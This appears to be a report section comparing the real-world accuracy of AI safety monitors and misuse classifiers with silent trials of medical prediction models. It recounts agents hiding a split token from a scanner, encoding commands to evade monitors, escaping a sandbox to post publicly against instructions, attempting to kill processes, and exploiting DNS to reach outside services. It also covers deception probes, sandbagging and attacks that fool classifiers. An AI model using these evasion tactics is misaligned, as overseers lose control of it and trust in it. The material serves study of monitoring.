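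OpenAI also warned that the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model might flag legitimate activity by mistake, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The warning did not include a false-alarm rate. Based on what it called retrospective testing, OpenAI believed that its production safeguards would have prevented an earlier security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A test on one known incident can reveal an obvious gap in the safeguards, but it cannot show how often they would miss new incidents.

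OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions, in a note added to its alignment tests, that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to misuse classifiers. Forkast reports a sensitivity below 11% for one Astra monitor when the model was told to evade oversight, but that monitor reads the model's reasoning and does not screen users' requests.

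An outside test suggests that the remaining errors may be substantial, both in refusing safe questions and in answering dangerous ones. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes a set of biology questions that the company sent to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Models from all four developers tended to refuse routine scientific questions more often than questions with a hidden biosecurity risk. On such a set, a refused question would be less likely to be dangerous than one picked at random, because the sensitivity is lower than the false positive rate.

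The filters may not be worse than guessing on ordinary traffic, because the risky questions came from red teaming and their danger was not obvious from the wording. LatchBio also could not separate the classifiers' performance from that of the companies' other safeguards.

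## Monitors of AI agents in testing and in use

An agent monitor checks what a language model does while it works on a task with tools such as a command line or a web browser, whereas a misuse classifier screens what people ask the model to do. Developers mainly want the monitor to catch agents that get around restrictions, mislead their users or sabotage the work.

Signs of misbehavior can be spread over a long trajectory, the full record of an agent's run, which may include hundreds of tool calls. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was supposed to solve a problem but instead tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked its first attempt after detecting an authentication token, a kind of password for software. The model then split the token into two fragments, disguised them and rejoined them while the program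 ran. A monitor that judged each command separately would have had only the fragments to examine.

People also disagree about labels, which often depend on why the agent acted. One of OpenAI's coding agents was asked for the time hundreds of times and eventually wrote instructions telling its user to delete a folder of security keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion, but some readers thought the model was trying to make the messages stop. A monitor that flagged this trajectory would be correct under only one of these explanations.

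For the most serious behaviour, such as an agent secretly pursuing a plan of its own, there may be no confirmed live cases. Few cases of any kind are public. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports covering the previous six months. Without confirmed cases, nobody can calculate a monitor's sensitivity from live data, so developers have to stage cases instead.

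### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor, a general-purpose language model called GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything the agent had read and done, along with the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from unusual or local set-ups. The more serious flags went to human reviewers within 30 minutes, so people usually learned of an action after the agent had taken it.

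In five months the system checked tens of millions of trajectories, according to IT Brief UK. None triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, which OpenAI's safety oversight and security teams reviewed. Many of these alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. The misbehaviour OpenAI found included agents encoding commands to get them past monitors, calling other versions of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet.

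A thousand alerts in at least 20 million trajectories is an alert rate of at most one in 20,000. Reviewers can handle that many, but this is not the false positive rate, because some of the alerts were correct. OpenAI does not seem to have reported how many alerts were correct, how many came from deliberate tests, or what share of bad trajectories the monitor missed.

The absence of top-level alerts is hard to interpret for the same reason. If a monitor with sensitivity Se finds nothing in *n* independent trajectories, the true rate is below about

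3 / (n × Se)

with 95% confidence. For 20 million trajectories, the limit is one in 6.7 million if the monitor catches every case and one in 670,000 if it catches a tenth of them. For scheming, nobody knows which value of Se to use.

As a check on misses, OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others they had not reported. This is encouraging, but employees probably report the most conspicuous cases. If agents misbehave 100 times and employees report only the 10 most obvious incidents, a monitor that flags those 10 and 30 of the other 90 has caught everything employees reported, but its sensitivity is only 40%.

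A monitor that is the same model as the agent may share its blind spots, and a scheming model might not report itself. OpenAI runs several monitors, including older models, over each trajectory, which should reduce this risk.

By October 2026 the monitoring had several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews trajectories, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. Layers save computing power and reviewers' time, but if each one passes on only the cases it finds suspicious, a case reaches a person only when every earlier layer has flagged it. Two such layers that catch 80% and 90% of bad trajectories would together catch about 72% if their errors were independent. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and uses red teams. The audits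 are probably the best of these for finding ordinary misses, since an incident is recorded only if somebody noticed it.

Monitors also can't catch problems in traffic they don't receive. After a research model broke out of its isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI extended monitoring to all internal use with tools, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

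The same article describes a live detection on 20 September. An agent in training exploited a fault in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took 2.5 hours. This would count as a success in a sensitivity figure regardless of the delay. OpenAI now has a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

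### Failures that the tests did not cover

OpenAI's July account concerns a different model, designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that the company's pre-release evaluations had not captured. Once, while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, it was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest rules, however, called for a public post on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub.

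OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better in long runs and gave users a clearer view of what the agent was doing. It also added a monitor that reads the trajectory as it develops and can pause the session so the user can decide whether to continue.

The incidents are evidence about the coverage of the tests more than about a classifier's accuracy. A classifier misses a case when it receives the case and scores it too low. Here, the pre-release tests had been built for models that gave up sooner, and they did not bring out what a more persistent model would do. A hospital would have the same problem if it tested a sepsis model on an archive without any children and then used it on a children's ward, even if the test result was correct for the cases in the archive.

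In a small test of the new monitor, OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of its misaligned actions. The account gives no counts. The replayed failures had prompted the new safeguards, so the test was closer to scoring a model on its training cases than to an external validation. The model also may not have misbehaved in the same way during the replay.

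OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. The outcome was harmless, but what the agent tried to do looks more serious, and a higher severity label would make the monitor's result worse.

OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The first safeguards were cautious by design, and the company has since tried to reduce needless interruptions without weakening the safeguards. OpenAI gives no error rates from before or after that tuning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, welcomes the pause but argues that a company that keeps patching the latest failure is "sitting on a time bomb". Tests built from past incidents have this weakness because they cover only failures already found.

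### Tests built from real usage

Ordinary usage can reveal failures that test writers did not think of. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to test a new model on such usage before release. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write its own. It then counts the bad behaviours in the new answers.

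*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* analyses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It uses the rate of bad behaviour in simulated deployment to forecast the live rate, which the researchers later measured in the same way. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, they recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before the model's release. The paper is one of the few direct comparisons of stored and live results for language models, though it concerns the model's behaviour and not a monitor's accuracy.

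Across all models, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. For behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 with GPT-5.4, forecasts from the simulation were right about whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases. Forecasts from a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right in only 54%.

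The team also separated two sources of error, much as Ötles and colleagues did at Michigan. They measured simulation error by simulating a model already in use and comparing the results with its real traffic. They measured the effect of changing usage by comparing forecasts from recent prompts with forecasts from the prompts users sent after the release. The simulation caused more of the error, especially in the worst forecasts. Simulation error is the language-model version of infrastructure shift, and OpenAI expects it to be easier to fix than a change in what users ask.

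Agents are harder to simulate because the simulation must include their tools' responses. In a test with 120,000 trajectories from employees' coding agents, OpenAI used a second language model to generate these responses. When that model had access to the original code and to records of earlier tool responses, the simulated runs passed for real ones 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. A model that could only guess which runs were real would produce a rate of 50%.

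Outside auditors have no access to private traffic, so OpenAI also replayed about 100,000 public WildChat conversations with five of its models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Auditors could therefore use the public conversations to detect large changes but not small ones.

Simulation cannot measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages, which probably excludes the gravest ones. If the graders that count bad answers miss a kind of deception in both simulated and live traffic, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low. Still, a forecast of a behaviour's prevalence is useful for choosing a monitor's threshold. When the behaviour is rare and the forecast is off by a factor of 1.5, the expected PPV is off by about the same factor.

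### Models that recognise a test

Unlike sepsis patients whose records are in a validation study, a language model may behave better if it recognises a test. The test would then understate how often the model misbehaves in use. It could also mislead a monitor's developers, who would set the monitor's threshold on the misbehaviour that remained in the tests, which might look different from misbehaviour in live use.

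OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. The model labelled as evaluations 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of simulated traffic (replayed conversations), and almost 100% of traditional tests such as SWE-Bench, a set of programming problems. By this measure, it could not tell simulated traffic from real traffic. Its written reasoning showed a similar pattern. Some traditional tests are harder to recognise, since OpenAI already draws many of its own from real traffic.

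A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of samples, a figure that excludes any recognition the model did not put into words. Samples with awareness contained less deception overall, but this pattern came from differences between the test environments. Within a single environment, awareness and deception had no consistent relationship. Apollo Research dropped its earlier interpretation that GPT-5 behaved better when it recognised a test, but still could not rule out that the model behaves better in tests than in use.

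### Deception probes outside their training data

An activation probe might detect deception that a model does not write down. Because confirmed live cases are rare, researchers train and test these probes mostly on staged ones. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), for instance, trains probes on role-played deception and tests them on insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at a task).

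Probes can lose most of their usefulness on examples unlike their training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five deception probes on such examples and found AUROCs between 0.571 and 0.722. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probes caught between 1.8% and 7.5% of the deceptive cases, while random guessing would catch 1%. If one case in 1,000 were deceptive, only about one in 134 alarms from the best probe would be correct.

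*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a much better AUROC for a probe that detects falsification by agents, but the probe still misses many bad trajectories at strict thresholds. On real trajectories from Google's Gemini, its AUROC was 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the bad trajectories when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it allowed 1%. If the scores followed normal distributions, this AUROC would imply a sensitivity of about 71% at the 1% false-alarm rate. Reviewers would have reason to want the stricter threshold, because false alarms add up over the turns of a long trajectory.

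The researchers replayed Gemini's trajectories through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and the *AgentDecept* probe read that model's internal states, not Gemini's. An outside auditor could therefore use the method on a closed model, but the probe cannot detect anything that Gemini computed and left out of the trajectory. The labels were judgements about which trajectories contained falsification, so the probe may have partly learned what the judges found suspicious.

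### Evidence before wider use

OpenAI set out its current requirements in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. A model moves from research to use by staff and then to public release, and each move requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, the company can stop training or withhold the release.

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI tests a model's alignment and monitorability before staff can use it outside the research sandbox. Monitorability is how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour. A model that writes its intention to cheat in its chain of thought is easier to monitor than one that does not. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting round security restrictions, while others replay records of work by Codex, the company's coding agent. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and automated attacks, and outside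 organisations test the most capable models. Staff also review alerts from internal use for changes in the model's behaviour.

The requirements in that description don't include a minimum sensitivity or a maximum false positive rate for the monitors. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further in principle. It calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but treats full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, as a goal.

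By reviewing internal alerts, OpenAI gets evidence from live use before the public has access. But employees mostly give agents software work and have little reason to misuse them, so a monitor that raises few alerts among staff may have to check different behaviour, and far more of it, after release.

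## Silent trials, shift detection and sampled review

A silent trial is usually the first chance to measure a monitor on live cases. After launch, many outcomes arrive late or never, so the people who run the monitor have to watch its scores for signs of change and read a sample of the cases it let through.

### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the team first freezes the model, its threshold and the software that prepares its inputs. If any of these changes during the trial, the results do not describe a single version. The system then scores each case as it arrives and stores the score where staff cannot see it, along with the exact inputs, the time and the version number. When the outcomes come in, the team compares them with the stored scores, using the same label and unit of analysis as in the retrospective test. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient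 similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes the Great Ormond Street trial, in which researchers grouped six months of results by month, which can reveal a decline that an overall figure would hide.

The log is useful before any outcomes are known. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends checking whether the inputs arrive reliably, whether more are missing than in the archive, and whether delays or the number of alarms would make the system impractical. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds a count of patients outside the groups the model was built for.

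The log should also record when the model fails to give a score. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, asked OpenAI's o3 model to rate how dangerous prompts were. o3 reasons before it answers, and it returns an empty answer if it reaches its token limit while still reasoning. At a limit of 80 tokens, Leong's fitted curve implies that nearly all simple harmless prompts would get a score, but only 13% of the attacks did, perhaps because they were longer. If the software using the scores treated an empty answer as "safe", most attacks would get through. The problem might barely show up in a silent trial, because so little live traffic is dangerous.

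### A model that flagged every kidney

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) gives a full account of the model for blocked kidneys in infants. The infants had hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. It can go away by itself, but some children need surgery, and doctors may repeat scans for years before they know which children do. The team, at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, trained a neural network to predict from ultrasound images whether a child would have surgery.

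The original data were 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on a random 20% of these scans. From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model on images from clinic visits without showing the results to the doctors. Its AUROC on these 523 scans was 0.50. The model flagged every kidney, so its specificity was 0%, but its sensitivity rose to 100%, which would have looked like an improvement if tracked alone.

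| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random held-out scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First trial, with age and side as extra inputs | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First trial, with images in the original format | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

The researchers first suspected that the patient population had changed. The children in the trial were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and 42% of the blocked kidneys were on the right side, up from 36%. Both differences were statistically significant, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC by only 0.01, and blanking out either one raised it to at most 0.57.

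The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Preparing the new images the same way did not help until the team also saved them as JPEGs and reloaded them. The AUROC then rose to 0.84 without any new training data. The network had presumably learned to rely on the slight changes that JPEG compression makes to an image.

The ranking had mostly recovered, but specificity was still 26%, so the threshold no longer suited the scores. The team had also tried several fixes on the same scans, so 0.84 was not an independent result. They added these scans to the training data, retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 new scans, where the AUROC was 0.92. At the rates in the table, about one alarm in five would be correct.

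The second trial is good evidence that the repair worked at this hospital, though its 75 scans of blocked kidneys came from only 28 children. Kwong and colleagues also report a sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup, including 100% in girls, but the figure for girls is based on only six scans of blocked kidneys.

### When outcomes take too long

Lung cancer may take months to confirm, and nobody may ever learn how someone used a chatbot's answer. Joshi and colleagues suggest measuring an earlier outcome that correlates with the one of interest. For a misuse filter, the earlier outcome could be a reviewer's verdict on the conversation.

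Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran a commercial system silently on 13,802 chest X-rays that family doctors in Greater Manchester had requested. The system can detect 124 kinds of abnormality, and each hospital has to choose which ones move an X-ray to the front of the queue. The team used the live X-rays to measure how many patients each choice would flag. Instead of waiting for these patients' outcomes, they estimated sensitivity by running the system on X-rays from 1,282 past patients with lung cancer.

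| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Past cancers flagged | Live X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

The hospitals' specialists chose the list of 32. The trial gave them a realistic estimate of the workload before launch, but its estimate of sensitivity was still retrospective. That estimate included only cancers for which the original radiologist had reported an abnormality, so it does not show whether the system would catch cancers that radiologists overlook.

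The team also had to assume that 1% of the live X-rays showed a cancer. If the true figure were anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, specificity would stay between 78.7% and 79.9%, but the PPV would range from about 2% to 9%. Shadow deployments of AI filters, such as Anthropic's, have the same gap, because they measure only how much live traffic a filter flags, while other tests measure what it misses.

Silent trials have no standard design or name. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as alternatives. A 2026 scoping review led by Lana Tikhomirov found large differences in how researchers run the trials and what they measure, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Some trials used measures with little clinical value, and others reported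 the bare minimum, with no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. There are no formal guidelines yet. Some of the reviewers belong to a project that is writing them, so they have an interest in showing that guidelines are needed, but the variety they describe makes it hard to compare silent trials from different hospitals.

There is also little published evidence from after launch. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases and found only 18 studies of how clinical AI is evaluated, monitored or governed after development. Only some followed a system in live use, mostly in rich countries and in radiology. The search excluded hospitals' internal reports, so hospitals may do more monitoring than has been published.

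### Detecting change without labels

After launch, a monitoring system can watch data that are available immediately, such as the classifier's inputs or scores. Leong compares the most recent scores, usually the last 100, with a fixed reference set from normal traffic. The measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = max |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x, and the maximum is over all values of x. If 95% of the reference scores are below 0.2 but only 70% of the recent ones are, D is at least 0.25.

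D is rarely zero even when nothing has changed, and a system that recalculates it after every message has many chances to get an unusually high value. To set the alarm level, Leong ran 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest D in each stream, and took the 97th percentile of those 50 values. About 3% of unchanged streams should then cause an alarm. In the tests, between 2% and 9.5% did, depending on the classifier. With 50 streams, the 97th percentile is imprecise because it depends almost entirely on the two highest values.

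A change in scores does not always mean a change in accuracy. If more novelists start using a chatbot, a filter may give more messages middling scores and still classify them all correctly. Accuracy can also fall while the scores stay the same, for instance when a company tightens its usage policy.

Leong found that switching from a uniform set of harmless prompts to a mixture that included code and creative writing raised the false-alarm rate from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. In another test, Leong inserted attacks that an algorithm had optimised to fool DeBERTa, a small text classifier. Most of the successful attacks scored about as low as harmless prompts, and the system monitoring DeBERTa's scores failed to detect the change in 38 of 40 runs.

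The main experiment covered four safety classifiers and five kinds of change in 800 runs. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. The system raised an alarm in every run, but Leong counts only 694 (86.8%) as valid detections. In the others, either the alarm came before the change or a matching stream without any change also triggered an alarm. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 40 messages.

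These results are much better than a company should expect in practice, because nearly all traffic switched at once from harmless to mostly harmful prompts. If only a share ε of messages changes, the true distance between the two distributions is at most ε. In one test the alarm level was 0.187, so nearly a fifth of the traffic would have to change before the true distance reached it. Similarly, detecting 80% of changes in a separate simulation required 20% of the traffic to change.

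CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, detected a change in 4% of the simulated traffic after about 930 messages. But 4% is 400 times the prevalence of 1 in 10,000 used in earlier examples. CUSUM also raised false alarms on mixed harmless traffic, in 6.6% of streams in one run of the experiment and in all of them in another. Score monitoring can therefore detect a broad change in how people use a chatbot, but probably not a few skilled attackers.

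### Estimating whether each verdict is correct

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, monitor a quantity more closely related to accuracy, the probability that a safety classifier's verdict is wrong. They train activation probes to estimate it from the classifier's internal states. They use separate probes for "safe" verdicts, which can only be wrong by missing something harmful, and "unsafe" verdicts, which can only be wrong as false alarms.

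If the probes are well calibrated, the average of these probabilities estimates the error rate. For example, if 1,000 passed messages have an average error probability of 2%, about 20 of them should have been blocked. This method needs no new labels, but a change in traffic may spoil the probes' calibration too. The researchers acknowledge this, so their alarm counts how many verdicts look doubtful instead of relying on the estimated error rate.

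They tested the method on Meta's Llama Guard 3 with WildGuardMix, a public set of labelled prompts and answers. After 2,000 ordinary items, the share of the stream from a category of harm that the probes had not been trained on rose from zero to 30% over the next 19,000 items. The system raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5% of traffic. By then about 420 items from that category had arrived, though not all of them were harmful.

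The system also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 unchanged streams. A simpler system that applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to the classifier's scores also detected all 100 changes, at a typical share of 13.4%, and raised no false alarms. The probes' slightly earlier alarms may reflect a more sensitive alarm level, so this test does not show that estimating correctness detects change better.

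The probes are more clearly useful for correcting verdicts. Across three classifiers and two datasets, they caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed. All changes in traffic were simulated, and the data were in English with one exchange per item. The method also requires access to the classifier's internal states.

### Reading the cases that nobody flagged

An alarm about a change in scores is a reason to label some cases, but only labels can show how many dangerous ones the monitor misses. Suppose reviewers find *n* dangerous cases in a random sample of all traffic, and the monitor flagged every one. If its true miss rate were *m*, the probability of this result would be (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *m* at which that probability falls to 5%:

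m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The model missed none of the six scans of blocked kidneys in girls, but the exact formula, which is needed here, gives an upper bound of 39% on the miss rate. The same reasoning applies to false alarms. Leong reports that two language models wrongly flagged none of 1,000 harmless prompts and gives an upper bound of 0.37%. This is slightly above 3/n because it comes from a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5% beyond the upper end.

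To show that a filter misses less than 1% of dangerous messages, reviewers need 300 dangerous cases with no misses. If 1 message in 10,000 is dangerous, they have to read about three million random messages to find that many, which takes 50,000 hours at one minute each. If the filter misses one of the 300, they can only show that its miss rate is below about 1.6%. A filter that misses 10% of dangerous messages will almost certainly fail this test, but reviewers could still use the same 300 cases to estimate its miss rate at roughly 7% to 14%.

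Reviewers can save work by reading all the alarms, which are few, and sampling more heavily from unflagged messages with high scores than from those with low scores. To keep the estimate of total misses unbiased, they have to weight each miss by the inverse of its group's sampling rate. If they read one in ten messages from a group, each miss they find there counts as ten.

Suppose a filter correctly flags 900 dangerous messages and misses 100, which are among 10 million unflagged messages. Most of the missed messages score just below the threshold.

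| Unflagged messages | Number | Misses | Messages read | Misses expected in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring 1% | 100,000 | 80 | 10,000 | 8 |
| The rest | 9,900,000 | 20 | 10,000 | 0.02 |

Reading 20,000 messages this way should find about eight misses, while a random sample of the same size would probably contain none. Those eight represent 80 misses, so the estimated miss rate is 80 out of 980, or 8%, close to the true 10%.

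Weighted sampling is weakest in the low-scoring group. Finding no misses in a sample of 10,000 messages shows only that fewer than 3 in 10,000 are misses, which could still mean 2,970 misses in a group of 9.9 million. The filter's true miss rate could be as high as 77%. To rule out more than 10 misses in this group, reviewers would again have to read about three million messages. Weighted sampling is therefore efficient for counting near misses, but it provides little protection against attacks that the filter confidently scores as harmless.

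Such confident misses may be common. Of the unsafe items that Llama Guard 3 passed on one dataset, Sandoval and Topcu's probes caught 70% using the model's internal states, but only 22% using just its score. Reviewers could use a second classifier to choose which messages to read. In Leong's tests, comparing DeBERTa's scores with Llama Guard's exposed 37 of 49 attacks that had got past DeBERTa. But someone who knows both classifiers can try to fool both. With full access to two versions of DeBERTa, an attack algorithm got both scores below the threshold for 11 of 20 prompts, though some of these prompts started with low scores.

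Labelling errors also matter more when danger is rare. In the example, only one unflagged message in 100,000 is a real miss. If reviewers wrongly label 1% of harmless messages as dangerous, they will record about 1,000 false misses for every real one. Someone therefore needs to check every apparent miss again, especially when the first reviewer is automatic. The language model that supplied Sandoval and Topcu's labels agreed with human labels on 92% to 93% of items.

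### Repairing a monitor and testing it again

How to repair a model depends on what went wrong. The kidney model gave live images nearly identical scores until the team fixed the file format, so no new threshold could have separated the images.

If a monitor still ranks cases well but raises too many alarms, a new threshold may be enough. After the format fix, the kidney model's sensitivity was 99%, above the team's 90% target, so a higher threshold would have removed some false alarms with an acceptable loss of sensitivity. Measuring how many more dangerous cases a monitor will miss at the new threshold requires testing it on such cases.

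Recalibration corrects the predicted risks without changing their order. A common method is to fit two numbers, *a* and *b*, to recent labelled cases:

log odds of new risk = a + b × log odds of old risk

Changing *a* raises or lowers all the risks, and changing *b* spreads them out or pulls them together. Suppose only 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have the condition, and *b* stays at 1. The correction multiplies every patient's odds by 0.44, so a predicted risk of 50% becomes 31%. The AUROC stays the same as long as *b* is positive. But if the hospital's alarm threshold is a risk of 20%, fewer patients will now reach it, so staff also have to reconsider the threshold.

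Retraining is necessary when the ranking itself has worsened. It requires the most labels and can introduce new faults, for instance if treatment prompted by the monitor has changed the outcomes. It also changes what the scores mean, so the four health systems that retrained the second Epic sepsis model needed different thresholds.

Sandoval and Topcu tested a repair procedure that tries the options that take less work first. After each alarm, they labelled 300 recent items and updated the probes without changing the classifier. A repair passed if, on 300 other items, sensitivity was at most 5 percentage points lower than before the change in traffic and the false positive rate was at most 5 points higher. If it failed, they added more labels, up to 1,200. The procedure succeeded in 79 of 100 cases, usually at the first attempt, and the other 21 would have required retraining the classifier.

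In many of the successful cases, there had been little to repair. Sensitivity rose in 44 of the 79 cases, stayed the same in 27 and fell in 8. The tests were also too small to show reliably whether sensitivity had fallen by more than the permitted 5 points, because the standard error of the measured sensitivity was 3 to 7 points.

The researchers retrained the classifier for one of the failed cases. Its sensitivity rose by 6 points, but it also blocked more harmless items, exceeding the permitted false positive rate in four of five training runs. With updated probes added, it passed in all five. The original classifier with updated probes also passed the same test, which used 2,820 items. Its recorded failure came from an earlier test of 300 items, too few to measure sensitivity precisely, so the retraining may have been unnecessary.

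After each successful repair, the researchers updated the system's record of normal traffic to include the new kind of harm. In five experiments they introduced new kinds of harm one after another, and in two of these the system eventually failed to raise an alarm. By then, earlier attacks made up 43% of the traffic it treated as normal in one experiment and 54% in the other. Without an alarm, the procedure collected no labels, so it could not show whether the new attacks were getting through. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged cases could have provided some of those labels, because it does not depend on an alarm.

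## How far the medical evidence predicts the performance of AI monitors

Companies do not seem to publish their monitors' miss rates in live use, so anyone who needs an estimate has to rely on evidence from another field, and medicine has the longest record. The argument for using medical evidence is that a sepsis alarm and a misuse filter are both classifiers trained on past labels. Both can do worse in use because the held-out score was too high, the cases changed, the data arrived in a different form, or people changed how they label. AI monitors have already shown most of these problems. If the argument holds, a new AI monitor should lose about 0.04 of AUROC in a new setting, as medical models do on average, with wide variation.

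Most of the medical evidence, though, comes from testing models on archived data from another hospital. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis* covers 75 studies, of which 27 reported an external test and only three had any prospective evidence. The figure borrowed from medicine is therefore a better estimate of the effect of changing sites than of the effect of going live. For an AI monitor, the closest equivalent of a new hospital is probably a new product, a new group of users or a new version of the underlying language model.

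### Reasons to expect a larger gap

Attackers adapt to monitors, and the medical average does not include any comparable effect. Malware and jailbreak detectors both did much worse on later data. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their improved probes did not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the probe. For determined attackers, the medical figure is at best an estimate of how much performance a monitor loses before they start to adapt.

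Dangerous training examples are also mostly synthetic, but how this affects the gap is less clear. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, took harmful requests from 31 public collections and had Claude rewrite each one as a real person might type it, then write a harmless twin that kept most of the words. For example, a question about printing passable banknotes had a twin about stage money. They did this because many public datasets were too easy. On some, a probe reached a near-perfect AUROC after 32 labelled examples because the wording alone revealed the label.

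Easy synthetic examples inflate the held-out score and widen the gap between it and performance in deployment. Harmless synthetic examples that closely resemble dangerous requests may lower the score and narrow the gap, because most real traffic looks nothing like a dangerous request and is easier to classify. A developer who knows only that the examples are synthetic cannot tell which way the score is biased.

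Undiscovered misses prevent anyone from repairing a monitor, although they don't make it worse on its first day. Leong points out that a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80% produces no error signal until labels arrive, and in live safety systems they usually don't arrive in real time. Hospitals learn about most sepsis cases within days, whereas an AI monitor's true gap could keep growing while the measured gap stays near zero.

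### When the underlying model is replaced

Companies often replace the language model whose activations a probe was trained on. Medicine has no close counterpart to this change, except perhaps the Boston hospital's switch to new diagnosis codes.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four tasks on two open models and kept the probes unchanged while compressing or fine-tuning the models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, caused median AUROC losses of only 0.002 to 0.006. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, caused a median loss of 0.037. This happens to equal the average loss of intensive-care models at new hospitals. The share of tests with a loss of at least 0.05 was also similar, at 43% after LoRA and about half in intensive care.

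The match is encouraging for the argument from medicine, but it is partly a coincidence because the figure depends on which probes Duan chose. Across all updates, 57% of tests of a probe for private information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% for a probe that separates safe prompts from unsafe ones that resemble them. The second probe's result may not carry over to other models. Its typical loss in Duan's tests was 0.01 or less after fine-tuning, but *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) used the same public prompts with a smaller model and found losses of 0.08 to 0.10 after training on refusals.

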